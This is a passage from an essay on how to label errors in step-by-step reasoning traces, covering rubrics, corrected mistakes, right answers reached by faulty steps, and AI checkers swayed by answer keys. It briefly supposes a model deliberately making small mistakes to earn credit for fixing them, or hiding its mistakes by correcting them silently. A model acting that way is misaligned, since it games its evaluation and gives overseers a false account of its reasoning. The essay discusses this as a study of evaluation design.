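They then looked at how the experts had worded their criteria. In one scenario, a student wants to keep a German shepherd at college. One response failed the human-written criterion, which required it to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room was suitable and humane for a large, active dog. The same response passed a model-written criterion about whether dorm or campus life would suit the dog. Across 5,181 such pairs of similar criteria, responses met the human-written one 81.4 per cent of the time and the model-written one 89.4 per cent of the time.

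Zhu and Lazar applied MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should be one most good responses would meet. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 human criteria for the 500 public scenarios and proposed a rewrite for each one it flagged as breaking the rule. A second model reviewed the rewrites. This process changed 44 per cent of the criteria. One had required a response to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist "with an unclear path forward". The new version required it to address the practical implications of declining medication, including the effect on treatment options. With the rewritten rubrics, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

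The 44 per cent depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three models that Zhu and Lazar compared. On a sample of 100 scenarios, all three agreed that a criterion was too specific in only 23.8 per cent of cases for human-written criteria and 5.8 per cent for model-written ones. The experts therefore seem to have broken the rule more often, though model judges may also be biased towards the way models write.

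The rise in scores is weaker evidence, because a more general criterion is nearly always easier to meet. Five models met 52 to 59 per cent of the changed criteria by weight before the rewrite and 94 to 97 per cent after it. A test that almost every response passes cannot show that the reasoning is good. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored within a point of GPT-5.4.

Some rewrites also changed what a criterion was about. One criterion concerned the bad precedent set by ignoring a therapist's advice. Its rewrite concerned the significance of the advice and the user's reasons for hesitating, and didn't mention precedent. Zhu and Lazar concede that rubrics of this kind cannot test whether a recommendation fits the argument for it.

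### When an unmentioned consideration is an error

Their strongest point is that omitting a relevant consideration does not prove bad reasoning. Nobody can fit every consideration into one answer, and a good argument has to select and organise them. In one scenario, a music journalist called Alex has to decide whether to write about a favourite band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the human rubric included the point that the other members may be blameless, and only GPT-5.4's included the point that Alex's lifelong devotion to the band could bias the decision. An annotator who treated either rubric as complete could find an omission in a trace that satisfied the other.

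The scores of the experts' own arguments also support this. Specialists who tried to analyse all the relevant considerations in about 500 words still fell well short of full marks on rubrics written by other specialists.

Some omissions are real errors, however, and the writer's principle helps to identify them. Suppose two people conclude that the climbers should turn back, and neither mentions the hypoxia treatment:

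> A. No research justifies taking a confused climber higher, so the team should turn back.

> B. Alex could die if the team goes on, and the team would lose only a season's work if it turns back. Turning back therefore does the most good, so the team should turn back.

In A, omitting the treatment is harmless if the writer's principle holds, because that principle rules out continuing, whatever the research benefit. An annotator may still reject the principle. In B, the omission is an error because the writer's principle requires counting everyone affected, including the patients the research might save, and counting them could change the conclusion. MoReBench would deduct the same three points from both.

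Annotators with different ethical views can apply this test, because they only have to judge whether the missing consideration could change the conclusion under the principle that the trace relies on. When that principle is unclear, as it is in many traces, the annotator should record the consideration as unmentioned and leave the step's own label unchanged. The exception is an omission that would matter under almost any ethical theory, such as leaving out Alex's symptoms when recommending to keep climbing.

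## Mistakes that are later corrected

Nina was reasoning well, not correcting a mistake, when she gave up her principle because of the sheriff. But writers also take back claims they should not have made, and sometimes they stop relying on a false claim without admitting it was false. In all these cases the trace still contains a sentence that its conclusion does not use, and annotators have to decide whether that sentence is a mistake.

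Suppose a school kitchen finds its freezer warm one Monday in October 2026, and a manager has to work out whether the manufacturer must pay for the repair. According to the file, the school bought the freezer in June 2024 and the guarantee covers motors for two years, so it has run out. The school must also report any fault within three days of finding it. The manager writes:

> 1. Suppose a cook left the freezer door open over the weekend.
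> 2. The door log shows it shut from Friday to Monday, so that was not the cause.
> 3. The fuse has blown twice this year, so it has probably blown again.
> 4. The electrician has just rung. The fuse is fine and the motor has burnt out, so it was not the fuse.
> 5. The school bought the freezer in June 2023.
> 6. No, that is the date on the oven's invoice. The school bought the freezer in June 2024.
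> 7. The cook found the freezer warm on Friday.
> 8. The cook found it on Monday and told the manufacturer on Wednesday, so the report was in time.
> 9. The guarantee covers motors for three years.
> 10. Three years from June 2024 is June 2027.
> 11. So the guarantee is still running, and the manufacturer must pay for a new motor.

In step 1, the manager only supposes that someone left the door open, so ruling this out in step 2 does not correct a mistake. Some annotation rules make this explicit. For example, the rules for physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) do not count exploratory search itself as an error.

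Step 3 is a hypothesis that the manager drops when new evidence arrives. It was reasonable before the electrician rang, and the word "probably" kept it from being an overstatement.

Step 5 is a false claim that the manager openly withdraws. Step 7 is also false, but step 8 uses the right day without comment, which is a silent bypass. The switch matters because a fault found on Friday and reported on Wednesday would have been two days late. The mistake in step 9 makes the conclusion false, and the manager never notices it.

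### Four rules, four sets of labels

An annotator could label this trace under any of four rules:

- **First error:** mark the earliest mistake and stop.
- **On its own:** mark every step that itself contains a false claim or a bad inference.
- **In context:** also mark steps that build on an earlier mistake.
- **Surviving errors:** mark a mistake only where the writer made it, and only if the conclusion still rests on it.

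| Step | First error | On its own | In context | Surviving errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Bought in June 2023 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| 7. Found on Friday | – | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| 9. Three-year guarantee | – | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10. Three years from June 2024 | – | – | Wrong | – |
| 11. Guarantee still running | – | Wrong | Wrong | – |

The other six steps don't count as wrong under any of the rules. Under "first error" and "surviving errors", the trace contains only one mistake, but a different one for each rule. An annotator who stops at the first error marks a date that the manager corrects one line later, and never reaches the guarantee. "On its own" and "in context" differ on step 10, which is a true statement about the calendar but matters only because of the false claim before it.

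### Steps that build on a mistake

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the "in context" rule for mathematical solutions because existing process reward models did badly on solutions that contain self-corrections. It labels a step wrong if the step builds on a mistake (error propagation), and correct if the step fixes the mistake or starts a new approach that is free of error (error cessation). A step that switches to a sound approach without mentioning the mistake therefore gets the same label as one that openly corrects it.

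In their worked example, a model has to find which of five runners had the second highest average speed. In step 5, it divides Briana's distance of 4 by her time of 2.5 and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. It ranks the runners using that figure in step 6, repeats the ranking in step 7, and rechecks the division in step 8 but concludes that it is right. It corrects the error in step 9. OpenAI's o1, which annotated the solution, marked steps 5 to 8 wrong and steps 9 to 11 correct.

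Step 8 begins with "Wait, let's recheck", so a program that looked for such phrases would have counted it as a correction. Step 9 also has a flaw, which shows that corrections need checking like any other step. It gives the right speed but rejects the old one on the grounds that 2.5 should not be greater than 4, which makes no sense.

Reviewers with university degrees accepted 96.3 per cent of o1's labels but only 66.8 per cent of those by GPT-4o, an older model. They saw each label and its explanation before judging it, which may have made them more lenient.

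Under this rule, the number of wrong steps depends heavily on how long a writer takes to notice a mistake. If the model had corrected Briana's speed in step 6, the same slip would have produced one wrong step instead of four. The instructions for *AudioProcessBench*, which covers reasoning about sound recordings, limit this a little, because a later step inherits an error only if it uses the false claim as a "load-bearing premise" rather than merely following it. The inherited error also takes the type of the original one. If a model mishears a word and then writes five steps that depend on it, the dataset will contain six errors of hearing, so a count of errors by type will be inflated unless it includes only the originals.

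### Repeating a false claim

The annotation protocol in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* follows the "on its own" rule. A step that repeats a false claim is a new error, but a valid inference from an earlier false premise is an error only if the step itself asserts something false.

In the paper's example, a model has to describe how blood flow in the leg veins appears on an ultrasound scan. The correct answer is "monophasic". The model's fifth step calls the flow triphasic, a pattern typical of arteries. The sixth invents a mechanism to explain this, and the seventh concludes that the right option is the one matching "the triphasic pattern observed in the lower limb veins". All three steps count as errors. The seventh is an error because it repeats the false claim, not because it follows two bad steps.

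Small changes of wording can therefore change the label. "If the flow is triphasic, the answer is C" would pass, although it leads to the same wrong answer. In the manager's trace, step 10 passes because it mentions only the calendar, but "So the guarantee runs until June 2027" would fail. The rule is reasonable for the paper's purpose of detecting when a model lacks medical knowledge and should look it up. A valid inference from a false premise reveals no new gap in that knowledge. The "in context" label is more useful to someone who wants to know which parts of an argument to rely on.

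It is hard to tell how consistently the annotators applied the distinction. A GPT model produced the labels, and its prompt only told it to judge each step independently, without mentioning repeated claims or conditional inferences. Two graduate students then checked the labels against medical references, but they divided the questions between them, so their agreement could not be measured.

### Errors that no longer matter

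The annotation prompt in *InT* (2026) comes close to the "surviving errors" rule. It targets the first critical error in a mathematical solution and excludes any error that the solution later recovers from. A model then proposes a replacement step to steer the solution away from the error, so mistakes the writer has already fixed don't need one. The prompt in *STEPS* similarly covers root-cause errors and excludes steps that merely inherit them.

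However, the *InT* prompt excludes errors that later steps correct "or dispute", and gives "let me double-check this claim" as an example of a dispute. Taken literally, this rule would excuse Briana's wrong speed as soon as step 8 rechecked it, even if the model had never found the mistake. A guide that excludes corrected errors should require the correction to succeed.

### Whether the writer noticed

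In their judge prompts for *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues split errors by whether the model noticed them. A step counts as backtracking if the model recognises a flaw in its earlier reasoning and changes direction there. If a later step contradicts a claim and the model never acknowledges this, the step that made the claim counts as an unresolved contradiction. Rejecting a candidate explanation because of the evidence counts as neither, because considering it was not a mistake.

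In the manager's trace, step 6 would count as backtracking and step 7 as an unresolved contradiction, while dropping the fuse in step 4 would be ordinary elimination. Step 9 would get no mark, because nothing later in the trace contradicts it. The split therefore misses step 9, the one mistake that makes the answer wrong, and it cannot detect any error that a writer makes consistently.

A separate prompt, in which the judge knows the correct answer and rates each step as helpful, neutral or harmful, would probably catch it. A step that corrects an error is rated helpful, however harmful the error was. But the judge must use hindsight, so a step that "looked reasonable and was wrong" is rated harmful. The manager's guess about the fuse could well get that rating, even though under the backtracking prompt such guesses are not mistakes. The ratings are a coherent measure of progress towards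 the answer, but using them to label errors would bring back the problem with hindsight in medicine.

### What counts as a correction

An annotator who wants to credit corrections has to decide how visible a correction must be. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, show how much depends on this. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They sorted the continuations into three types:

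- **Silent bypass:** the model ignores the altered step and reasons correctly.
- **Self-correction:** the model detects the problem and recovers.
- **Error propagation:** the model follows the altered step to a wrong answer.

A language model assigned most of the labels that were not obvious. Its prompt classed implicit correction, where the continuation simply uses the right value, as self-correction. In one case, the altered step stated that "not true" evaluates to true, and the continuation used false instead, without comment. This counted as a self-correction under the prompt, although Jia and Mu's own definition makes it a silent bypass. The manager's step 8 is the same kind of case.

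Jia and Mu had the 15,336 continuations without error propagation judged again under four prompts to see how much the prompt's wording affected the labels. The share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0 per cent, under the prompt with the strictest criteria for a bypass, to 89.2 per cent, under the prompt with the strictest criteria for a correction.

Two people then independently labelled 500 continuations without seeing the automatic labels. They followed written instructions to choose error propagation if the final answer was wrong. Otherwise, they chose self-correction if the continuation showed that the model had detected the altered claim, and silent bypass if it did not. They agreed on 97.4 per cent of the continuations (Cohen's kappa 0.93). Twelve of their 13 disagreements were between silent bypass and self-correction. They never disagreed about error propagation, which is unsurprising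 because that label depended only on the final answer.

Jia and Mu compared the human consensus with the four prompts on 419 of these continuations. The comparison covers only continuations that the four prompts had judged, so it leaves out those that the original labels classed as error propagation. Agreement was:

| Prompt | Agreement with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Strict about corrections | 84.2% |
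| Original, with the clause on implicit correction | 63.0% |
| "Reference-sensitive" | 48.7% |
| Strict about bypasses | 20.3% |

The sample deliberately included many cases on which the prompts disagreed, so these figures can be used to rank the prompts but not to estimate how often each would match people's labels on ordinary traces. They also don't show that the strict definition of a correction is right, because the annotators' instructions required a sign that the model had detected the error, and a prompt with a similar requirement was bound to match their labels best. The more useful finding is that two people with the same written definition agreed almost perfectly, while changing the definition changed most of the labels. A dataset that reports how often a model "corrects itself" therefore also needs to state its definition.

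The altered steps also came from the researchers, not the model. A model might respond differently to its own mistakes, which are likely to be subtler than a flat contradiction of the previous step.

### Should a repaired mistake count?

One reason to record corrected mistakes is that they show a model's tendency to make them. Suppose a model misreads 20 dates in 100 traces and corrects 18 of them. Counting only the 2 uncorrected errors would hide how much the result depends on rechecking. If a user then asks for shorter answers, with no room to recheck, many of the other 18 mistakes could go uncorrected.

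Readers may also act on a mistake before it is corrected. Someone reading the manager's trace as it was being written might stop at step 7, conclude that the school had reported the fault too late, and hire a private repairer. The danger is greater when the writer is an AI agent that acts between steps, because it may have sent an email or changed a file by the time it notices the mistake, and a later step cannot always undo the consequences.

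The main argument against recording repaired mistakes is that doing so penalises honesty. An annotator who reads "No, that is the date on the oven's invoice" knows where to find an error. If the manager had silently switched to the right date, a hurried annotator might have missed the error, and if the manager had never written down the wrong date, there would have been nothing to find. Anyone whose score falls with each recorded mistake therefore has a reason to correct silently or to leave first thoughts out. The trace would then look cleaner but be less useful to a reader who wants to know how the writer reached the answer.

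Discouraging revision could be harmful, because models may already revise too little. In one *AbductionBench* task, eight models had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived over four to six rounds. In 78.5 per cent of 400 attempts, the model gave the same answer in every round. Only seven attempts went from a wrong first answer to a right final one.

Rewarding visible corrections is a risky alternative, since a model could learn to make small mistakes in order to fix them. It is also unclear whether more correction means better reasoning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) treats an increase in backtracking after training as a sign of improvement. *AbductionBench*, by several of the same researchers, found that backtracking in the middle of a trace was more common when the answer was wrong. These findings could both be true if hard questions cause more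 mistakes and so give a model more to correct.

The argument about honesty is a strong reason not to subtract points for a repaired mistake, but a weaker reason not to record it. An auditor needs to know about the wrong invoice, while a person choosing between two finished answers mostly does not. *CodeTracer* (2026), which labels the work of coding agents, has a "trial-and-error" category for steps that contributed nothing to the result. If a run passes all its tests, the category includes faulty changes that were later replaced. This avoids calling them errors, but a user who sees only the category cannot tell a sensible experiment from a careless slip.

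### Recording the fault and the repair

A better solution is to label the fault and its repair separately. For the manager's trace, the record would look like this:

| Fault | Made at | Repaired at | Kind of repair | Conclusion rests on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchase date | 5 | 6 | Open | No |
| Wrong day | 7 | 8 | Silent | No |
| Wrong length of guarantee | 9 | Never | – | Yes |

The supposition about the door and the hypothesis about the fuse do not get rows, because neither was a fault. Step 10 does not get one either, since it only inherits the third fault, but the annotator should link it to that fault's row. Step 11 needs the same link, with a note that it repeats the false claim. With those links, a user can work out the labels under all four rules. For example, the first error is the lowest number in the "made at" column, and the surviving errors are the rows that end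 in "yes".

Parts of this scheme are already in use. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of AI agents, annotators record where each error begins, where the agent recognises it, and whether and where it recovers. An agent can recover without showing that it recognised the error. If the same error returns after a recovery, it counts as a new one, so the manager would make a new error by returning to June 2023 in step 11. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) has the model write one type of step to report an error and another to correct it.

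The main drawback is that annotators need more time. Under the "first error" rule they could stop at step 5 of the manager's trace, but here they have to read all 11 steps and follow each fault to the end. They also have to make more judgments they can disagree on, such as whether a repair was open or silent and whether the conclusion still depends on a false claim. In a legal opinion with two independent grounds, or an ethical argument that weighs many reasons, deciding whether the conclusion depends on a fault may be harder than finding the fault.

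Developers who train a process reward model on the record still have to choose a rule for turning the table into scores, including how much a repaired mistake should count, but they can change that rule later without paying anyone to label the traces again.

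## Right answers reached by wrong steps

The manager's mistake about the guarantee went uncorrected and made the answer wrong. An uncorrected mistake can also leave the answer right. In the first trace about the tenant, the writer gave the deadline for notice as 15 May instead of 1 May, but still correctly concluded that the notice was in time. Anyone who judges reasoning by its answer will miss such mistakes, including worse ones where the answer is right only by chance.

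### Justified, true and lucky

Philosophers had often defined knowledge as justified true belief. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) gave two counterexamples. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but he doesn't know it, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket and Jones won't get the job.

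In the other, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or their friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's Ford turns out to be rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Suppose Smith writes down his reasoning about the job. An annotator who marks false claims would mark "Jones will get the job" as wrong. Under the working definition from informal logic, a step is wrong if the reasons for it were not good enough at the time. Smith made no mistake by that definition, because the president's word was good evidence and the inference from it was valid. Reaching the right answer by luck therefore does not prove that any step was badly reasoned.

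Some philosophers hold that nobody can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false premise. Turri (2019), in *Knowledge From Falsehood*, tested whether ordinary people's judgments fit this view. He gave each of 240 people one short story. In one, Michael has bet that an actress will not wear a red dress. He sees a photograph in which her dress looks blue, and reasons that it is blue and therefore not red. The dress is green. Participants who read this story, or a similar one about a birthday present, mostly said that the character knew the conclusion but not the premise. They credited the character with knowing the conclusion about as readily as participants who read versions with a true premise.

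In earlier experiments, people denied that someone knew a conclusion that was true by luck. In one case, a woman buys a stone from a jeweller's diamond display, puts it in her jacket pocket and concludes that she has a diamond in the pocket. The stone is a fake, but her grandmother once sewed a real diamond into the lining. The diamond and dress cases seem to differ in how much the evidence supports without the false premise. A dress that looks blue in a photograph is unlikely to be red, whatever its exact colour, but buying a fake diamond is no evidence of a real one in the lining. Turri does not think that ordinary opinion settles the philosophical dispute. Annotators can still use the contrast to distinguish a false step that the conclusion didn't need from one that was its only support.

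### Having a good reason and relying on it

People can also have a good reason for a belief but hold it because of a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* recounts an example by Keith Lehrer. A superstitious lawyer believes, because of a card reading, that a client is innocent of the last of eight murders. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that proves the client's innocence. But the murders were so gruesome that the lawyer badly wants to believe the killer of all eight victims has been found. The argument alone could not overcome that wish, so the lawyer believes the client is innocent only because of faith in the cards.

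Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, holding that a lawyer who believes something solely because of the cards is not justified in believing it. In philosophers' terms, a belief is propositionally justified when the person has a good reason for it, and doxastically justified when the person bases it on good reasons (*A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*).

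Most accounts of what a belief is based on are causal, meaning that the reason must produce or sustain the belief in the right way. A written argument cannot show whether the reasons it gives did so. If the lawyer wrote out the complicated proof and did not mention the cards, an annotator could correctly mark every step as sound.

Immanuel Kant drew a similar distinction for actions. In a passage reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*, a shopkeeper charges inexperienced customers a fair price, but only out of self-interest. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, yet the action has no moral worth. *About the Groundwork*, a commentary on the book that contains the example, explains that in Kant's view a wrong action can still have moral worth if the person sincerely believed it was a duty and did it for that reason.

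Suppose the shopkeeper writes, "Fair prices bring customers back, so I should charge this man the usual price." A Kantian annotator could accept the conclusion and reject the reason. If the shopkeeper instead wrote about fairness and left out the profit motive, the annotator would find nothing to reject in the trace.

### Four cases behind a right answer

The tenant's lease shows how differently a right answer can go with a wrong reason. The lease ends on 30 June and requires sixty days' notice, so notice was due by 1 May. The tenant's letter reached the landlord on 29 April. In each of these cases, the writer correctly concludes that the notice was in time:

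| Case | What the writer did |
|---|---|
| Luck | Relied on a letter from another tenant, which arrived on 20 April |
| Errors that cancel | Misread the end of the lease as 30 July and the notice period as ninety days, which also gives a deadline of 1 May |
| An error the conclusion did not need | Counted back from 30 June incorrectly and got 15 May |
| A stated reason that was not the real one | Sided with the tenant out of friendship, then wrote out a correct calculation |

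To tell the cases apart, an annotator can correct the errors and see whether the rest of the trace still supports the answer. It does when 15 May is corrected to 1 May. But when the other tenant's letter is removed, nothing in the trace shows when the right letter arrived, so the answer is unsupported. This test doesn't settle whether the writer reasoned badly. Relying on the wrong letter was careless if it bore another tenant's name, but it may have been reasonable if the landlord had copied the wrong date into this tenant's record.

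Errors that cancel need more care, because correcting only one of them can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the annotator changes the end date to 30 June but leaves the notice period at ninety days, the deadline becomes 1 April and the tenant seems to be late. Correcting both errors restores the right deadline. An annotator who stops at the first error will miss the second, and might wrongly conclude that the answer was right by luck alone.

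The friend's trace has no error to correct. Its problem is faithfulness, which means whether a trace reflects what produced the answer. To test this, someone could give the writer the same file with an arrival date of 3 May, once under a stranger's name and once under the friend's. If the writer excuses only the friend, friendship probably influenced the original answer too. That would be a good reason to distrust the writer, but not to mark a correct calculation as wrong.

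### Why courts sometimes ignore a wrong reason

Appeal courts have to decide what to do when a trial contained a mistake but may have ended correctly. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), prosecutors had charged 32 people with a single conspiracy to obtain loans by fraud. The evidence showed eight separate conspiracies, linked by one man, Simon Brown. The trial judge wrongly told the jury that it could treat them as one. The government argued that the error was harmless because it had enough evidence to convict each defendant in a separate trial.

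The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test and reversed the convictions. It held that judges must ask whether the error substantially influenced the jury, not whether enough evidence would remain without it. The verdict stands if the judges are sure the error had little or no effect, but not if they have grave doubts. The question about Lehrer's lawyer is similar, because good evidence in the file does not show that the jury relied on it.

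The test is stricter for constitutional errors. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the Supreme Court held that such an error is harmless only if its harmlessness is clear beyond a reasonable doubt, according to an encyclopaedia article on *Kotteakos v. United States*. Before that, courts had reversed convictions after juries heard forced confessions, even when the other evidence seemed to make guilt clear.

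Appeal courts are more forgiving when a judge reaches the right result by faulty legal reasoning. *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937) concerned tax on shares that Gowran had received as a dividend. On appeal, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts, the tax commissioner defended the same tax bill with a new argument. He argued that even if the dividend was not taxable, Gowran had sold the shares that year, and the whole price was income because they had cost him nothing. The case is associated with the rule that an appeal court must affirm a correct decision even if the lower court relied on a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason.

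Government agencies do not get this benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) concerned the reorganisation of a company that owned utilities. While the Commission was considering the plans, the company's managers bought more than 12,000 of its preferred shares. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers exchange these shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. The managers had to give up the shares for what they had paid, plus interest.

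The Commission said it did this because principles already established by the courts required it. The U.S. Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission then argued that its own experience with reorganisations justified the order, but the Court would not uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not used when making it. The Commission reconsidered the case and again decided against the managers, this time based on its own judgment. The Court upheld that decision in 1947.

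In 1943 the Court had explained why it treated agencies differently from lower courts. If an appeal court can supply the right legal reason itself, sending the case back for a judge to reinstate the same result would waste time. But if the result depends on a fact that only a jury may decide, or on a policy judgment that Congress has left to an agency, the appeal court cannot decide it for them. Reviewing courts may therefore replace a bad reason only when the question is theirs to decide. This also fits *Kotteakos*, because guilt was for the jury to decide.

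An annotator can apply the same distinction. Whether the tenant gave notice in time does not depend on anyone's reasons, so the answer can be right even if the argument for it is bad. But suppose the law allows a sentence of two to six years, and a judge imposes four only because she wrongly believes that four is the minimum. That sentence is lawful, but calling it "the right answer" would be misleading, because she never considered whether two or three years would be enough. The same is true of many business plans and moral decisions that depend on how someone weighs the reasons.

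In both cases, the bad step should still be labeled wrong, even though the answer is right. Similarly, an appeal court that affirms a decision on a different ground does not make the original ground correct.

### Faulty diagnosis without harm

Doctors' mistakes often have no visible consequence. *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012) measured how often this happens by looking for faulty steps as well as bad outcomes. Four experienced internists reviewed the records of 247 patients with breathlessness in five Dutch hospitals, using a questionnaire that covered the whole process from asking about the patient's history to checking the diagnosis during treatment. They counted a fault if it contributed to a diagnostic error or could have, a deliberately low threshold.

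They found 565 faults in 163 of the cases (66 per cent). A diagnostic error occurred in 34 cases and harm to the patient in 28, with eight cases in both groups:

| | Diagnostic error or harm | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fault | 44 | 119 |
| No fault | 10 | 74 |

Cases with a diagnostic error averaged 4.7 faults, and other cases averaged 1.9. Cases with harm averaged 4.9 faults, and those without harm averaged 2.0. Faults therefore seem to matter, but most cases with faults ended without a diagnostic error or harm. A reviewer who looked for faults only after a bad outcome would have missed 119 of the 163 cases with faults. That reviewer might also have blamed doctors who had done nothing wrong in the ten cases that had a bad outcome but no fault. In one of these ten, the patient had a rare lung disease that was hard to detect. The doctors followed the correct process and found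 it a week later.

Of 72 cases, the reviewers could explain why a fault had done no harm in 51, and in the other 21 nobody knew whether harm had followed. In 18 of the explained cases, the doctors found the correct diagnosis in time. In 16, the treatment for a wrong diagnosis also helped with the condition they had missed. In 11 the patient was lucky, and in 6 the faults were trivial. One patient probably had a serious urinary infection that the doctors missed because they ordered no cultures, but antibiotics for another disease probably prevented harm. An annotator who judged that diagnosis by the patient's recovery would have credited the doctors for a benefit they had not intended.

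A researcher also interviewed the treating doctors about their decisions. In 56 of the 476 faults with a classified cause, the doctor claimed to have done the missing check without recording it. One said, for example, that they usually checked the pressure in the neck veins but did not always write it down when it was normal. These cases are the reverse of the lawyer who leaves out the cards, because the record may omit a good step the doctor took. However, the doctors may have given answers that made them look better.

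The counts are uncertain. When two reviewers independently read the same 25 records, Cohen's kappa was only 0.28 for whether a case contained any fault, and with so few records the true figure could be much higher or close to zero. The reviewers could also see how the cases had turned out, and may have searched harder for faults after a bad outcome, which could explain part of the difference between 4.7 and 1.9 faults. Zwaan and colleagues think hindsight had little effect because most faulty cases had good outcomes, but that doesn't rule out a harder search in the cases that ended badly.

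Some researchers label a reasoning step according to whether the final answer was right. In *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012) used software to classify how pathologists diagnosed skin diseases from slides. If a pathologist repeatedly noted one finding and immediately entered a diagnosis, the software recorded a "heuristic" when the diagnosis was correct and a "bias" when it was wrong. The same shortcut could therefore get either label. For anchoring, which means settling early on a first impression, the software instead checked whether the pathologist's later findings supported the final diagnosis. This is a better way to label a step because the label depends on the evidence.

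### Physics solutions with a hidden mistake

*AI checkers* are language models that look for mistakes in another model's trace. Developers often give them the right answer, but this may help them check only the answer, not the steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Will Yeadon and colleagues, September 2026) tests the two tasks separately. The researchers had three models each answer 79 physics questions in numbered steps. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The researchers planted no errors, and they kept only questions with exact answers to make lucky guesses less likely.

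Each of the 237 traces got one label for its final answer and another for its first false step. A step is false if it makes a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and giving it up is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is, even if nothing later relies on it. For example, a model can apply conservation of energy correctly and then drop it because it doesn't help, but applying it incorrectly is a false step.

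The researchers did not count a plausible claim as false just because the trace gave too little support for it. This makes the rule easier to apply, but also more lenient than the working definition from informal logic, because a guess that happened to be true could pass.

Even with this narrow definition, locating the first error was hard. In a pilot, six annotators independently labelled 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9 per cent of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43.4 per cent of the time on which step contained the first one. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised the second figure to 64.3 per cent. These figures are not corrected for chance. Exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement, so the researchers settled on their rule for it.

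For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the traces, and two language models debated the labels for all 237. The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The final labels were:

- 130 traces with a right answer and no error
- 83 traces with a wrong answer
- 24 traces with a right answer and an error

The 24 errors had very different effects on the argument:

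| Role of the error | Traces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or part of an abandoned attempt | 8 | A model gives a wrong value and later calculates the right one |
| Side claim | 7 | A model misdescribes a wave's phase when the question asks only for its amplitude |
| Calculation error that left the answer unchanged | 7 | The same wrong factor appears in both halves of a calculation, and its square is 1 |
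| Essential to the argument | 2 | A model explains a change in the wrong quantity |

In the last example, the model had to say, among other things, whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when someone fits a mute to the bridge. It answered "down" and gave the decrease in amplitude as the reason. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass. In the other lucky trace, the model had to count how many values in a series lie below 14. It wrongly treated two of them as identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both fall below 14 and the count was still right.

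Only two of the 237 traces therefore reached the right answer through an argument that did not support it. In the other 22, the error was real, but the final answer did not depend on it.

### What checkers do with the right answer

Yeadon and colleagues had eight AI checkers examine the traces, first without the reference answer and then, in a separate test, with an answer described as known to be correct. They warned the checkers that a right answer could follow a false step. When the checkers had the answer, the share of wrong-answer traces they flagged rose by an average of 29.9 percentage points. For the 24 traces that had a right answer but contained an error, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the result is not evidence of a gain, but it does not establish a decline.

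A single overall score hides the difference. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the faulty traces that a checker flags and the clean ones that it passes. Giving the checkers the answer raised it from 0.637 to 0.796. But a program that read no reasoning, and flagged a trace only when its final answer was wrong, would catch 83 of the 107 faulty traces and pass all 130 clean ones. Its score would be

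(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888.

It would beat the checkers' average without finding any of the 24 hidden errors.

The researchers then kept the traces the same and changed only the answer that seven of the checkers saw. When they presented a trace's own wrong answer as correct, the share of these traces that the checkers flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true answer and 0.389 lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a checker had located the exact first error without seeing an answer. The checkers passed the trace in 98 of these cases when they saw the false answer, but in only two when they saw the true answer.

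Checkers also flagged more clean traces when the researchers gave them a wrong answer alongside the trace. The share flagged rose by 0.580, and in 82.9 per cent of the newly flagged cases the checker blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, not just the conclusion. It is reasonable to infer from a reliable answer that a trace with a different answer contains an error somewhere. But these checkers also identified a specific step as wrong when, according to the researchers' labels, it contained no error.

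### From physics to law and medicine

These results probably matter outside physics, because in any field it is easier to compare two answers than to check an argument. A legal annotator may have the court's judgment, and a medical annotator may have the final diagnosis. Either could approve a trace because its conclusion matches, or look for a faulty step because its conclusion differs. Yeadon and colleagues tested only AI checkers, but the experiments on hindsight and outcome bias show that people can be influenced in similar ways.

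Unreliable answer keys make the problem worse. The researchers reviewed 99 questions, judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically defective, and corrected the ones they kept. A court's judgment can also be a faulty key. If checkers rely heavily on the key, their labels for individual steps may repeat its mistakes.

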